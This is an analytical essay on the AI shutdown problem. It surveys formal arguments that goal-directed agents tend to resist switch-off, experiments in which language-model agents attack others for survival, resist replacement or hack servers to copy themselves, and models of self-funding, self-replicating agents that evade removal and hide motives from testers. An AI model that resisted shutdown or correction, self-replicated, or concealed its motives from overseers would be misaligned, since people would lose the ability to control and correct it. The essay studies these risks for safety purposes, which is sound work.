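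The penalty needed depends on how much the system would lose by being switched off. Suppose the robot must serve one cup a day for 1,000 days, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good before the first. Leaving the switch alone now loses it ten cups on average, so a penalty of 1 no longer deters it from disabling the switch. Designers could choose an enormous penalty, but they would still have to define interference. A robot that loses points for disabling its switch might lock the kitchen door or persuade its owner to go out. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each into an objective, and that people have strong economic motives to sell AI before it is safe.

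LeCun did not think designers had to foresee everything. They could correct an objective when it caused trouble, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximizing clicks. Russell drew the opposite lesson from Facebook, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, but Facebook did not have to correct a system that might resist. Changing a system's objective usually makes the original one less likely to be achieved, so a system that protects itself from shutdown has the same reason to protect itself from correction. LeCun's plan works if the system accepts correction, but he and Russell disagreed partly about whether it would.

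In 2024, Elliott Thornley published a theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. A robot with LeCun's penalty does care about the tampering, so the theorem does not apply to it.

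Designers might instead try to make shutdown acceptable to the robot by giving it some credit, s, when somebody switches it off. Preventing shutdown then gains the robot q × (1 − s), which is zero when s = 1. If s is above 1, the robot does better by getting itself switched off. Thornley's theorem covers that case too, since an agent that prefers the results of shutdown will press the button. The credit therefore has to match what the robot would have received by continuing, which is easy to set for one cup of coffee but hard for a job whose value nobody knows in advance.

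### How many goals favour staying on

One example cannot show how common the incentive is. Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove a general result during the 2019 debate, later wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that the participants had been confused. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective. He did credit the article with a good question: if people choose the objective, why must it be one that rewards power-seeking?

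*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many reward functions. Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

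The proof about shutdown works by swapping rewards between states. If an agent can end up permanently in a library, in a workshop or switched off, there are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among these states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by avoiding it. With 99 other final states, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

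Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this that allows for chance events. They applied it to *Pac-Man*, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Most reward functions, not just the game's own scoring, would favour avoiding the ghost at first, because dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

These results assume that the environment is finite and that the agent can fully observe it and acts optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to g = 1 in the coffee problem. An agent that gives less weight to later rewards might not avoid shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In that paper, the tendency to seek power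 comes from how easily changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it towards other outcomes, an idea close to Flint's retargetability. The tendency holds for any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, even if it does not find the best option.

In the proofs, "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers choose rewards deliberately. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can choose one of the two favourable arrangements out of six. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that a function which does not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. The theorems therefore answer LeCun and Zador's claim that self-protection needs an evolved instinct, but not Turner's version of the question, which is about objectives that people have chosen with care.

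Turner has since warned that reward changes a system's internal workings during training but does not necessarily make reward, or whatever it was meant to represent, the system's goal. This warning applies to his own work, because even with a complete count of reward functions, we would not know what a trained language model will pursue.

### When seeking power is the default

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney considers what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew only that it had goals. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Its best option if it survives is therefore at least as good as destruction, and an agent with randomly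 selected goals is more likely to choose survival.

Tarsney acknowledges that this idealizes the situation. Doing nothing is not always equivalent to being gone. For example, an agent whose goal was to free its computer for another program could not achieve that by sitting idle. The argument also leaves out what an agent usually has to give up to prevent shutdown. Tarsney does show that almost any agent will accept at least a small risk to gain power that widens its options in every direction, as much more money or computing power might.

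Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such choices by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

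| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with anything except one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent seeks the first kind of power, and the demanding agent seeks the second. An observer can't predict either choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or trying would set back their goals badly. If even the most powerful agents have no real chance of such power, instrumental convergence may predict little. Tarsney therefore does not settle how dangerous future systems will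 be, and says that their goals might be nothing like a random selection.

An agent may not pursue power even when power would serve its goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the instrumental argument can accept this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, without assuming that goals are random, that if a goal requires a system to run for some time, early shutdown must make success less likely. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the system will do. The coffee robot's incentive was worth only 0.01, and a mild dislike of frightening its owner might have outweighed it.

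### Chess programs and conditional goals

The philosopher Maarten Boudry revived much of LeCun and Zador's case in 2026 in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. Evolved animals carry their goals from one situation to the next, and nearly all of those goals depend on staying alive. Boudry argues that designers can instead give machines goals that apply only while the machines are running and are always subject to new instructions. He observes that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. He makes an exception for machines that compete and copy themselves without human supervision, since natural selection could give them a survival drive.

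*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* uses the same example to argue the opposite, that a program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the game is over. Both observations are correct. The chess program cannot act on this reason because it models only the board and can only move pieces. It resembles a coffee robot with no way to prevent shutdown. A software agent that can read about the server it runs on and issue commands to it could act on such a reason. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies in the real world. The models that broke out of their tests in 2026 did find such strategies, so this part of his answer no longer holds.

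Boudry also suggests telling the system that any resistance to shutdown will reduce its reward to zero. This works for the coffee robot when the risk of shutdown is 1%, because resisting would reduce its expected reward from 0.99 to zero. If shutdown is certain, however, the robot gets zero whether it resists or not, so it has no reason to cooperate unless the penalty makes its reward negative. The rule also depends on detecting resistance. Under Boudry's rule, a perfectly patient robot expects 1 − d from resisting and 1 − q from cooperating, where d is the chance of detection and q is the chance of shutdown. It therefore does better by resisting whenever detection is less likely than shutdown, so a system that is almost sure to be shut down would need an almost perfect monitor.

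Boudry's proposal may still work, but engineers have to design and test for indifference to shutdown. They cannot assume it just because machines did not evolve.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton restated the instrumental argument in a strong form. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and will adopt survival as a goal even if nobody gives it that goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that human intelligence does not work this way, and that people who go to fetch a coffee do not first gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

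Mitchell's example counts against the idea that intelligent agents pursue one goal at any cost, but it does not refute the argument that an agent would protect itself as a means to its goals. People rarely expect anyone to stop them from getting coffee, and they have many other goals that a struggle would damage. Hinton's word "will" is still too strong, because an agent would protect itself for this reason only if it expected shutdown to prevent its goal, had some means of avoiding shutdown, and had no other goals that outweighed the gain.

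### What language models do when survival is at stake

When a language model protects itself in an experiment, it may have worked out that its task requires it to keep running. It may also be imitating the people and fictional robots in its training text, most of whom want to live, or following a prompt that told it to survive. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the situation. Self-protection that serves a task should stop when survival no longer helps with the task. Imitation may change when researchers put the same rules in a different story. Self-protection that comes from an instruction should disappear when they remove it from the prompt.

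Some experiments instruct models to survive, so they can test only how models follow that instruction. In the simulations of *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), for example, the default prompt told each agent that its primary goal was to survive for 13 rounds. Self-protective behaviour under that prompt cannot show that a model would have adopted the goal by itself.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by language models on a 30-by-30 grid without giving them an objective. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and gained 50 from a square with food. They could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules. It did, however, tell the agents that they would "die" if their energy ran out.

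In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test but told each agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told a single agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or led through poison, and they warned in the prompt that an agent that stepped on poison would soon die.

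| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the treasure instruction, safe route | Followed it, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
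| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The results are too weak to support Masumori and Ikegami's claim that the attacks are the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the game sentence and once with it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, although Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models were more aggressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to its neighbour in 83% of trials.

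The attacks do not support the instrumental argument either. The agents had no task in that test, so survival could not have been a means to completing one. Imitation is a better explanation, and Masumori and Ikegami propose that models learn survival-oriented decision-making from human-written text. The game sentence did not change the rules or payoffs, yet GPT-4o attacked less often after reading it. In another simulation, an agent wrote notes about maintaining "colony viability", although the prompt Masumori and Ikegami print does not mention a colony. The prompt may also have contributed to the attacks, because it stated that agents could "attack and kill" others. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they removed "kill", but they do not report removing the warning about death.

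The treasure experiment did include a task. When the route was poisoned, four models followed the instruction only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time, with or without poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the four models' behavior as putting survival before the task. If they are right, it conflicts with the instrumental argument that an agent should value its survival only as far as getting the treasure requires. But an agent told that it would die "soon" might have doubted that it would live to reach the treasure, which would give it reason to stay back even if it cared only about the treasure. An experiment that guaranteed the agent enough time to collect the treasure before dying would separate the two explanations.

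In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) varied the goal and kept the environment the same. They ran five small language models together for 30 rounds. Each model used energy for every piece of text it produced, with larger models using more, and gained energy by answering exam questions. A model with no energy left shut down until another donated some. The prompt always gave staying active as the primary motivation, but it also included a goal of maximizing either the model's own energy or the group's total energy.

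In the main experiment, agents with the selfish goal never donated. When one of the smallest models had the group goal, 29% of its actions were donations, mostly to revive the two largest models. It never ran out of energy under the selfish goal, but it did in two of the five runs under the group goal. It put the group goal ahead of its own survival, even though the prompt had named survival as the primary motivation. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, since another agent could revive a donor.

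The donations that revived the two largest models followed the group goal but did not serve it very well, because those models earned less than half the energy they used. All three small models earned more than they used under the selfish goal, but none did under the group goal. A careful planner would probably have let the large models stay off. The agents may have been imitating helpful people as much as calculating how to raise the group's total. The result therefore shows that a stated goal can override survival, but not that the agents had worked out what survival was worth.

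In other experiments, some models facing shutdown or replacement have resisted it, though how often depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Boudry regards such behaviour as role-play, in which a model continues the story that the prompt began. The same explanation fits much of what happened on Masumori and Ikegami's grid. Role-play can still do harm if the model has real tools, and Boudry himself warns against giving current agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. But the origin of the behaviour affects how it can be prevented. Better prompts or different training text might remove an imitated fear of death, while a system that had worked out that shutdown would ruin its task could reach the same conclusion again with its next task.

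### Survival as a means and as the source of goals

Quanta Magazine also put Hinton's argument to Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose work on adaptivity helped shape the life-based account of agency. Di Paolo imagines a robot that keeps its skills only by using them but overheats if it uses them too much. Such a robot would have to look after itself constantly, and it might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow. It would care about existing before it cared about its user's goals. Quanta Magazine concludes that on this view Hinton must be wrong, because self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal.

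That conclusion may be right about what a system needs in order to care whether it exists, but a system that doesn't care might still prevent its own shutdown. The coffee robot has no stake in its own existence, yet it will use a step to prevent shutdown if it gives enough weight to later rewards and faces no penalty for doing so. Hinton can therefore be right about the behaviour even if Di Paolo is right that nothing matters to the machine.

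A system that protects itself only to achieve a goal has reason to do so only while its survival helps achieve that goal. LeCun noted that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to protect itself and its owner can turn it off. Having a replacement also weakens that reason. If a second robot would finish the job nine times out of ten, the first gains only 0.001 by preventing a 1% risk of shutdown, and a penalty ten times smaller than before would deter it from doing so. A replacement would not weaken the reason Di Paolo's robot has to protect itself, because that robot is concerned with its own continued existence.

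A system may also destroy itself to achieve its goal. In a discussion with readers of Human Progress' newsletter, Boudry gave the example of an intelligent drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. He took this as proof that an embodied agent need not have any instinct for self-preservation. A reader replied that the drone is self-preserving "until it isn't", because it has to reach the target before it can explode there. Boudry is right that the drone needs no underlying drive to live, but it may still dodge whatever people send to stop it, as the reader's reply suggests. If the goal is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, the system never finishes and may always have a reason to keep going.

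Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. A robot that valued only the data from Mars would go. It might protect itself fiercely until it had sent all the data, then let its batteries run down. Di Paolo's robot would be easier to recognize because it would object to ordinary work, whereas the other might do everything people asked until they tried to switch it off before it had sent all the data.

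## What self-maintenance would add to the risk from a machine

A robot that has to look after itself, like Di Paolo's, might be no worse than an unreliable employee. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) expects machines with needs of their own to be much more dangerous. He considers them a nearer threat than superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond any human's) because they would not have to be clever to do harm.

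### Machines that gather energy and reproduce

Hossaini argues that no amount of intelligence gives a machine a motive to act. In his view, only living things have ever made independent, self-interested decisions, and they do so because they have to capture energy and reproduce. Bacteria, slime moulds and insects did this long before any animal could reason. He sees hints that machines could take the same route. In 1998, for example, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its limited vision and memory helped. If such a robot could also produce its own replacements, Hossaini writes, it could cause widespread harm without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

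That "if" assumes most of what the robot lacks. To produce replacements, it would have to make motors and computer chips, which takes mines, factories and thousands of specialists. Learning to avoid obstacles does not bring it closer to making them. Smallpox is also an odd example for Hossaini, because he does not count viruses as alive. A harmful machine could spread by using other people's equipment, as a virus uses its host's cells, without maintaining itself in his sense.

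Hossaini wants standards for machines to be as universal and measurable as electrical codes, so that they do not depend on agreement about ethics. The standards would prohibit machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment. He would use energy audits of digital systems to detect agency that nobody had designed, and would search the internet's flows of energy and information for unexplained patterns, using an approach modelled on the search for extraterrestrial signals. He would adapt methods from epidemiology for containment.

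The rule on energy makes sense for a robot that forages for fuel, though it would also apply to a solar-powered road sign. It does little about software, which runs on a computer whose owner pays for the electricity. A program keeps running as long as somebody pays the bill or fails to notice it's there. An energy audit could easily miss a rogue program on a rented server, because the server might draw just as much power for any other heavy job. Epidemiology is more useful for software because it studies rates of spread and removal, which apply to anything that copies itself.

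### Money in place of food

A program that had to keep itself running would mostly need money. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* imagines a software agent whose creator gives it $50 and walks away. The agent wins a $40 job building a web page and spends $30 on computing to finish it, so it ends with $60 and can look for another job. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the condition for carrying on like this:

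```
expected revenue ≥ running the model + tools + servers
                   + transaction fees + failed attempts
```

Failed attempts can determine whether the agent earns enough to keep running. If clients paid for only 70% of those $40 jobs, the agent would earn $28 per job on average and spend $30. At a loss of $2 a job, its original $50 would last for about 25 jobs.

Such an agent comes closer to the 2009 definition of agency than an ordinary language model does. It uses computing to do work, the work earns payments, and the payments keep the computing running, so each process would stop without the others. Staying solvent is a viability condition, and an agent that switched to cheaper tools when its funds ran low would be regulating itself according to that condition. The wider version of the life-based criterion may therefore have to count a program as an agent when it pays its own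 bills, but not when a company pays them.

A strict theorist can answer that a program that runs out of money stays intact, like a robot with a flat battery. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Text to Life* that language models lie dormant between calls, and that researchers often consider self-sustainability out of reach for digital agents. A self-funding agent's activity is precarious because it stops when the money runs out, but most of the agent's parts would remain.

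A program that paid its own bills could keep running after its sponsor closed its accounts, which would stop an ordinary agent, though it would be no better at getting around obstacles. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent still depends on a host, which can shut it down however much money it has. If the agent can also rent new servers and start copies of itself there, it can survive the loss of any one server. Qu and colleagues call an agent fully self-sovereign when it can also revise its own strategies and code as conditions change. Even then, the agents they analyse keep the main objective that a developer gave them, and would go on working towards it if the developer lost control or died.

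### Growth without a plan

Copying changes the problem from stopping one system to reducing a population. Suppose each copy of a program produces an average of 0.3 new copies a week, while people remove 0.2 of the existing copies a week:

```
growth rate      = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per week
number of copies = starting number × e^(0.1 × weeks)
doubling time    = ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 7 weeks
```

Ten copies would become 20 in about seven weeks and about 1,800 in a year. No copy has to plan this or know that the others exist. Qu and colleagues state the general condition that a lineage persists when new copies appear faster than people take them down. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy. If they raised the removal rate to 0.35, the population would halve about every 14 weeks.

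With the original rates, and if the copies survive or fail independently, a population that begins with one copy has a two-in-three chance of dying out (0.2 ÷ 0.3), because people may remove the first few copies before they multiply. The chance is below 2% for a population that begins with ten, so catching an outbreak early helps much more than catching it late. Real copies would not be fully independent because they would share weaknesses, and one software update might remove most of them at once. They would also compete for the same jobs or poorly protected computers, which would eventually slow their growth.

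Selection can begin only if the copies differ and pass their differences on to later copies. Suppose one copy in a hundred has a heritable change that makes it harder to find, so that people remove only 0.15 of that type a week. That type then grows at 0.15 a week instead of 0.1, and after about 92 weeks it makes up half the population. This can happen even if nobody, including the program, has adopted concealment as a goal. Most computer viruses reproduce without heritable variation, but AI agents could vary more because they can keep different notes and rewrite their own tools.

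### Whether selection would make machines selfish

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine Dan Hendrycks's argument that selection will make AI systems selfish even while companies are still producing them. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. AI systems in a competitive market arguably meet all three, because companies copy and adapt the designs that succeed. Natural selection usually favours organisms that preserve themselves and compete for resources, so Hendrycks expects the same of AI.

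Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people will often leave no offspring. Whether selection favours selfishness therefore depends on who controls reproduction. At present, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with rivals in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated. A system that copied itself without human supervision would have gone feral, like an escaped farm animal. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, after competing for many generations, feral systems might strive for dominance and aggressively resist being switched off.

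Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could select for lethality, much as some breeders have selected for vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich also accept that market competition can produce unintended results. But they point out that aircraft and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators penalized accidents. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its makers do not understand its inner workings. In their view, this ignorance does not make selection blind, because breeders selected for useful traits long before anyone knew about DNA.

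The history of breeding is less reassuring than it may seem, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Likewise, developers who test for obedience are selecting systems that behave obediently in tests. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish system might hide its motives to pass. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, and selection was supposed to explain how it became so. They are right about the origin of selfishness, but a system might already protect itself as a means to completing its task, and testing could then favour the versions that hid this best. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out catastrophes of this kind, though they would call them Darwinian only if the selfishness had built up over generations.

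They also doubt that blind selection would shape highly intelligent machines, since such machines could direct their own development. A single machine might do so, but a population of competing machines would find it harder, because any lineage that limited its copying would soon be outnumbered by those that did not, unless it could enforce the limit on them as well.

### How close current systems are

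Selection among feral systems requires that they can copy themselves, and some AI systems can now do this in controlled tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a language model there. Some models refused, and the reported success rates exclude these refusals, which raises the rate for GPT-5.4 considerably.

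| Model | Release | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because the companies that run them keep the weights, so they installed an openly available Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. It runs on a single graphics processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. In one demonstration, it spread from one computer to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

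These targets were easy because each server had a single simple weakness and no further defences, and the instructions told the model which one to attack. Air and colleagues expect that outside the laboratory the main difficulty would be finding vulnerable servers powerful enough to run the model. But a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

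The models were also following instructions, so the results measure what they can do, not what they tend to do. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, whose measure of the ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though no model tried to replicate spontaneously. A person could still deliberately instruct a model to replicate, and it would then spread on stolen computing power whether or not it had any need to survive.

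Other assessments are more cautious. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, tested whether copies could persist and work in different computing environments, and found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty in retaining context. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It compared two 2025 studies with opposing findings, neither of which had shown sustained replication without human help under realistic conditions, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection. The experiments by Air and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence by covering the process from the break-in to a working copy, but their models did not have to pay for anything or avoid being detected.

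There is less evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. The software project *Automaton* advertises "the first AI that can earn its own existence", but the slogan is not evidence that it can. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one inexpensive model. At that price, a week of continuous computing would have cost the blogging agent about $168, leaving about $32 for servers and everything else. Other agents already hold cryptocurrency wallets, and the project Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete. Most of these depend on selling novelty cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules could end their income.

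A blog by samiopenlife, written as the diary of an AI agent, describes spending $2,370 in 79 days and earning $50. One platform suspended the agent's account without giving a reason, another rejected all its bids for work, and within 40 days it had lost all five of its sources of income. This is a single, unverified anecdote, but the obstacles match those that Qu and colleagues expect agents to face because many platforms check identities and ban automated accounts.

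The quality of agents' work is becoming less of an obstacle. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the index's real freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that does good work but cannot keep an honest account might turn to dishonest ones. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could drift into spam or fraud if they paid better, even if its developer did not intend this.

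### When people pay for the upkeep

Most AI systems persist because people want them to, and need no income of their own. If Tomczyk is right that people and machines can together form agents, the self-maintaining unit may be larger than the machine. When a person works with a smartphone, each one's next step may depend on what the other has just done. Tomczyk counts the two as one agent when they pursue something of value that the person could not achieve alone. Only the person is alive, and the person's body and purposes enable the whole to meet the conditions for agency.

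She extends the argument to groups, which form their own norms as their members communicate. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its components, and that members can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating acts of communication as the group's components, since each act prompts further ones. Mingers replies that Luhmann does not adequately explain how communication arises from the people involved. The dispute matters for a strict definition of "agent", but a group can keep a machine running whoever is right.

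A company that sells access to an AI model uses the revenue to pay for servers and for staff, who maintain the model and train its successor. The company comes much closer to maintaining itself than the model does, and the model contributes to the company's survival in roughly the way the pump contributes to the protocell's. A test of the model alone would detect no self-maintenance. Yet the model could be hard to withdraw, because employees, investors and customers would have reasons to keep it running.

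Tomczyk follows the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins in holding that an agent's boundaries depend partly on the observer's purpose. Cummins argued that a kitten and its mother count as one agent if an observer treats the family as the system. For safety, a useful boundary includes everything that would have to stop for the harm to stop. If a company is causing the harm, the boundary includes people whom a court can order to switch off the servers, but it may include no people if the cause is a program that pays its own running costs.

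Between those extremes, Qu and colleagues describe agents that share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent ones because developers profit from them. A developer can stop agents that rely on a shared wallet by withdrawing the money, but can't stop copies with their own wallets this way. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could let authorities freeze an agent's funds and hold the people who deployed it or benefited from it responsible.

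### Needs that can be satisfied

Self-maintenance could also make a machine more moderate, because bodily needs have limits. A person who has eaten enough gains nothing from another meal. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to give artificial agents needs of this kind. The agent has a set point for some internal quantity, its "drive" is its distance from the set point, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

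```
drive  = |10 − units held|
reward = drive before − drive after
```

| Unit | Reward with a set point of 10 | Reward for a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | +1 | +1 |
| 10th | +1 | +1 |
| 11th | −1 | +1 |
| 12th | −1 | +1 |

An agent that starts with four units can gain at most 6 by reaching the set point, while the maximizer can always gain more. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta repeat Pihlakas's earlier argument that goals with such limits lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour.

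Homeostatic rewards also bring machines closer to the life-based account of goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts the usual AI practice of having an engineer supply the reward with theories that trace reward to an organism's need to keep essential variables within viable bounds. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials and having them regulate their own condition, hoping the robots might develop something like feelings. Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese argued in 2022 that artificial agents need self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving for their surroundings to mean anything to them. Writing a set point into a reward function provides much less than that, because the program keeps running whether or not it reaches the set point.

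Even a real bodily need would limit only how much a machine consumed, not what it did to secure its supply. Suppose its body can safely hold ten units of fuel, it uses one a day, and deliveries sometimes fail. An eleventh unit would harm the machine if consumed but could be very useful in storage. Yoshida and colleagues report that agents with homeostatic rewards learn to prepare for trouble. In one simulation, an animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold learns to start shivering at the bell. A machine with similar foresight might hoard fuel or lock people out of the power station.

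A limit on the reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn its task, either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simulated agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three needs that grew over time, to see new views, pick things up and open doors, and received a reward for relieving them. Some agents could also press a button that reset all three needs to zero. The needs started at 0.5 each, and the drive was the sum of their squares:

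```
starting drive = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75
total relief   = starting drive − final drive ≤ 0.75
```

An agent could earn at most 0.75 in total from relief, however often it pressed the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the task and found that in all of them some route to the goal earned more than that, so ignoring the task was never the best policy. But agents with the button learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents with the button learned to solve the task in every run.

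The reward did not favour the failure, so Metoyer attributes it to the learning process. The agents' choices stayed close to random, which makes them useless but not dangerous. A capable machine that had discovered such a button might be dangerous if people tried to take the button away. Metoyer tested only small grid worlds and one standard learning method, but the results show that an exploit can ruin an agent's training even when the agent can gain only a limited amount from it.

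Language models can also fail to respect limits that they have understood. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple text-based management tasks. Each task had ten trials of 100 steps, and after every step the model received the current state and its reward. Both models mostly held one quantity near a target despite random changes. When they had to manage two such quantities, they often pushed one far past its target, though this lowered their reward, and sometimes neglected the other. One model began to consume more at each step than at the step before.

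The failures typically began after a period of success, and the models usually did not recover. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that language models may fall back on maximizing a single objective. A less alarming explanation they offer is that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. A model that had increased its consumption several times might keep increasing it by repeating the pattern, without trying to maximize anything. The tests do not show which explanation is right, and two small models from 2024 are weak evidence about current ones. Neither model needed the quantities it was managing, so the results are evidence about whether a model will keep to a limit in its instructions, but not about how it would behave if exceeding the limit really damaged it.

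Copying further weakens the reassurance that bounded needs offer. Suppose an agent needs $30 a day to run and earns $40. If it wants only to keep running, it can leave the other $10 alone. But if launching a copy costs $300, it can save the surplus and launch one every 30 days, as can each of its copies. After 360 days there would be 4,096 agents, if they could all find work. Each would still need only $30 a day, but together they would need almost $123,000. Bounded needs can therefore limit a population's total demands only if something also limits its size.

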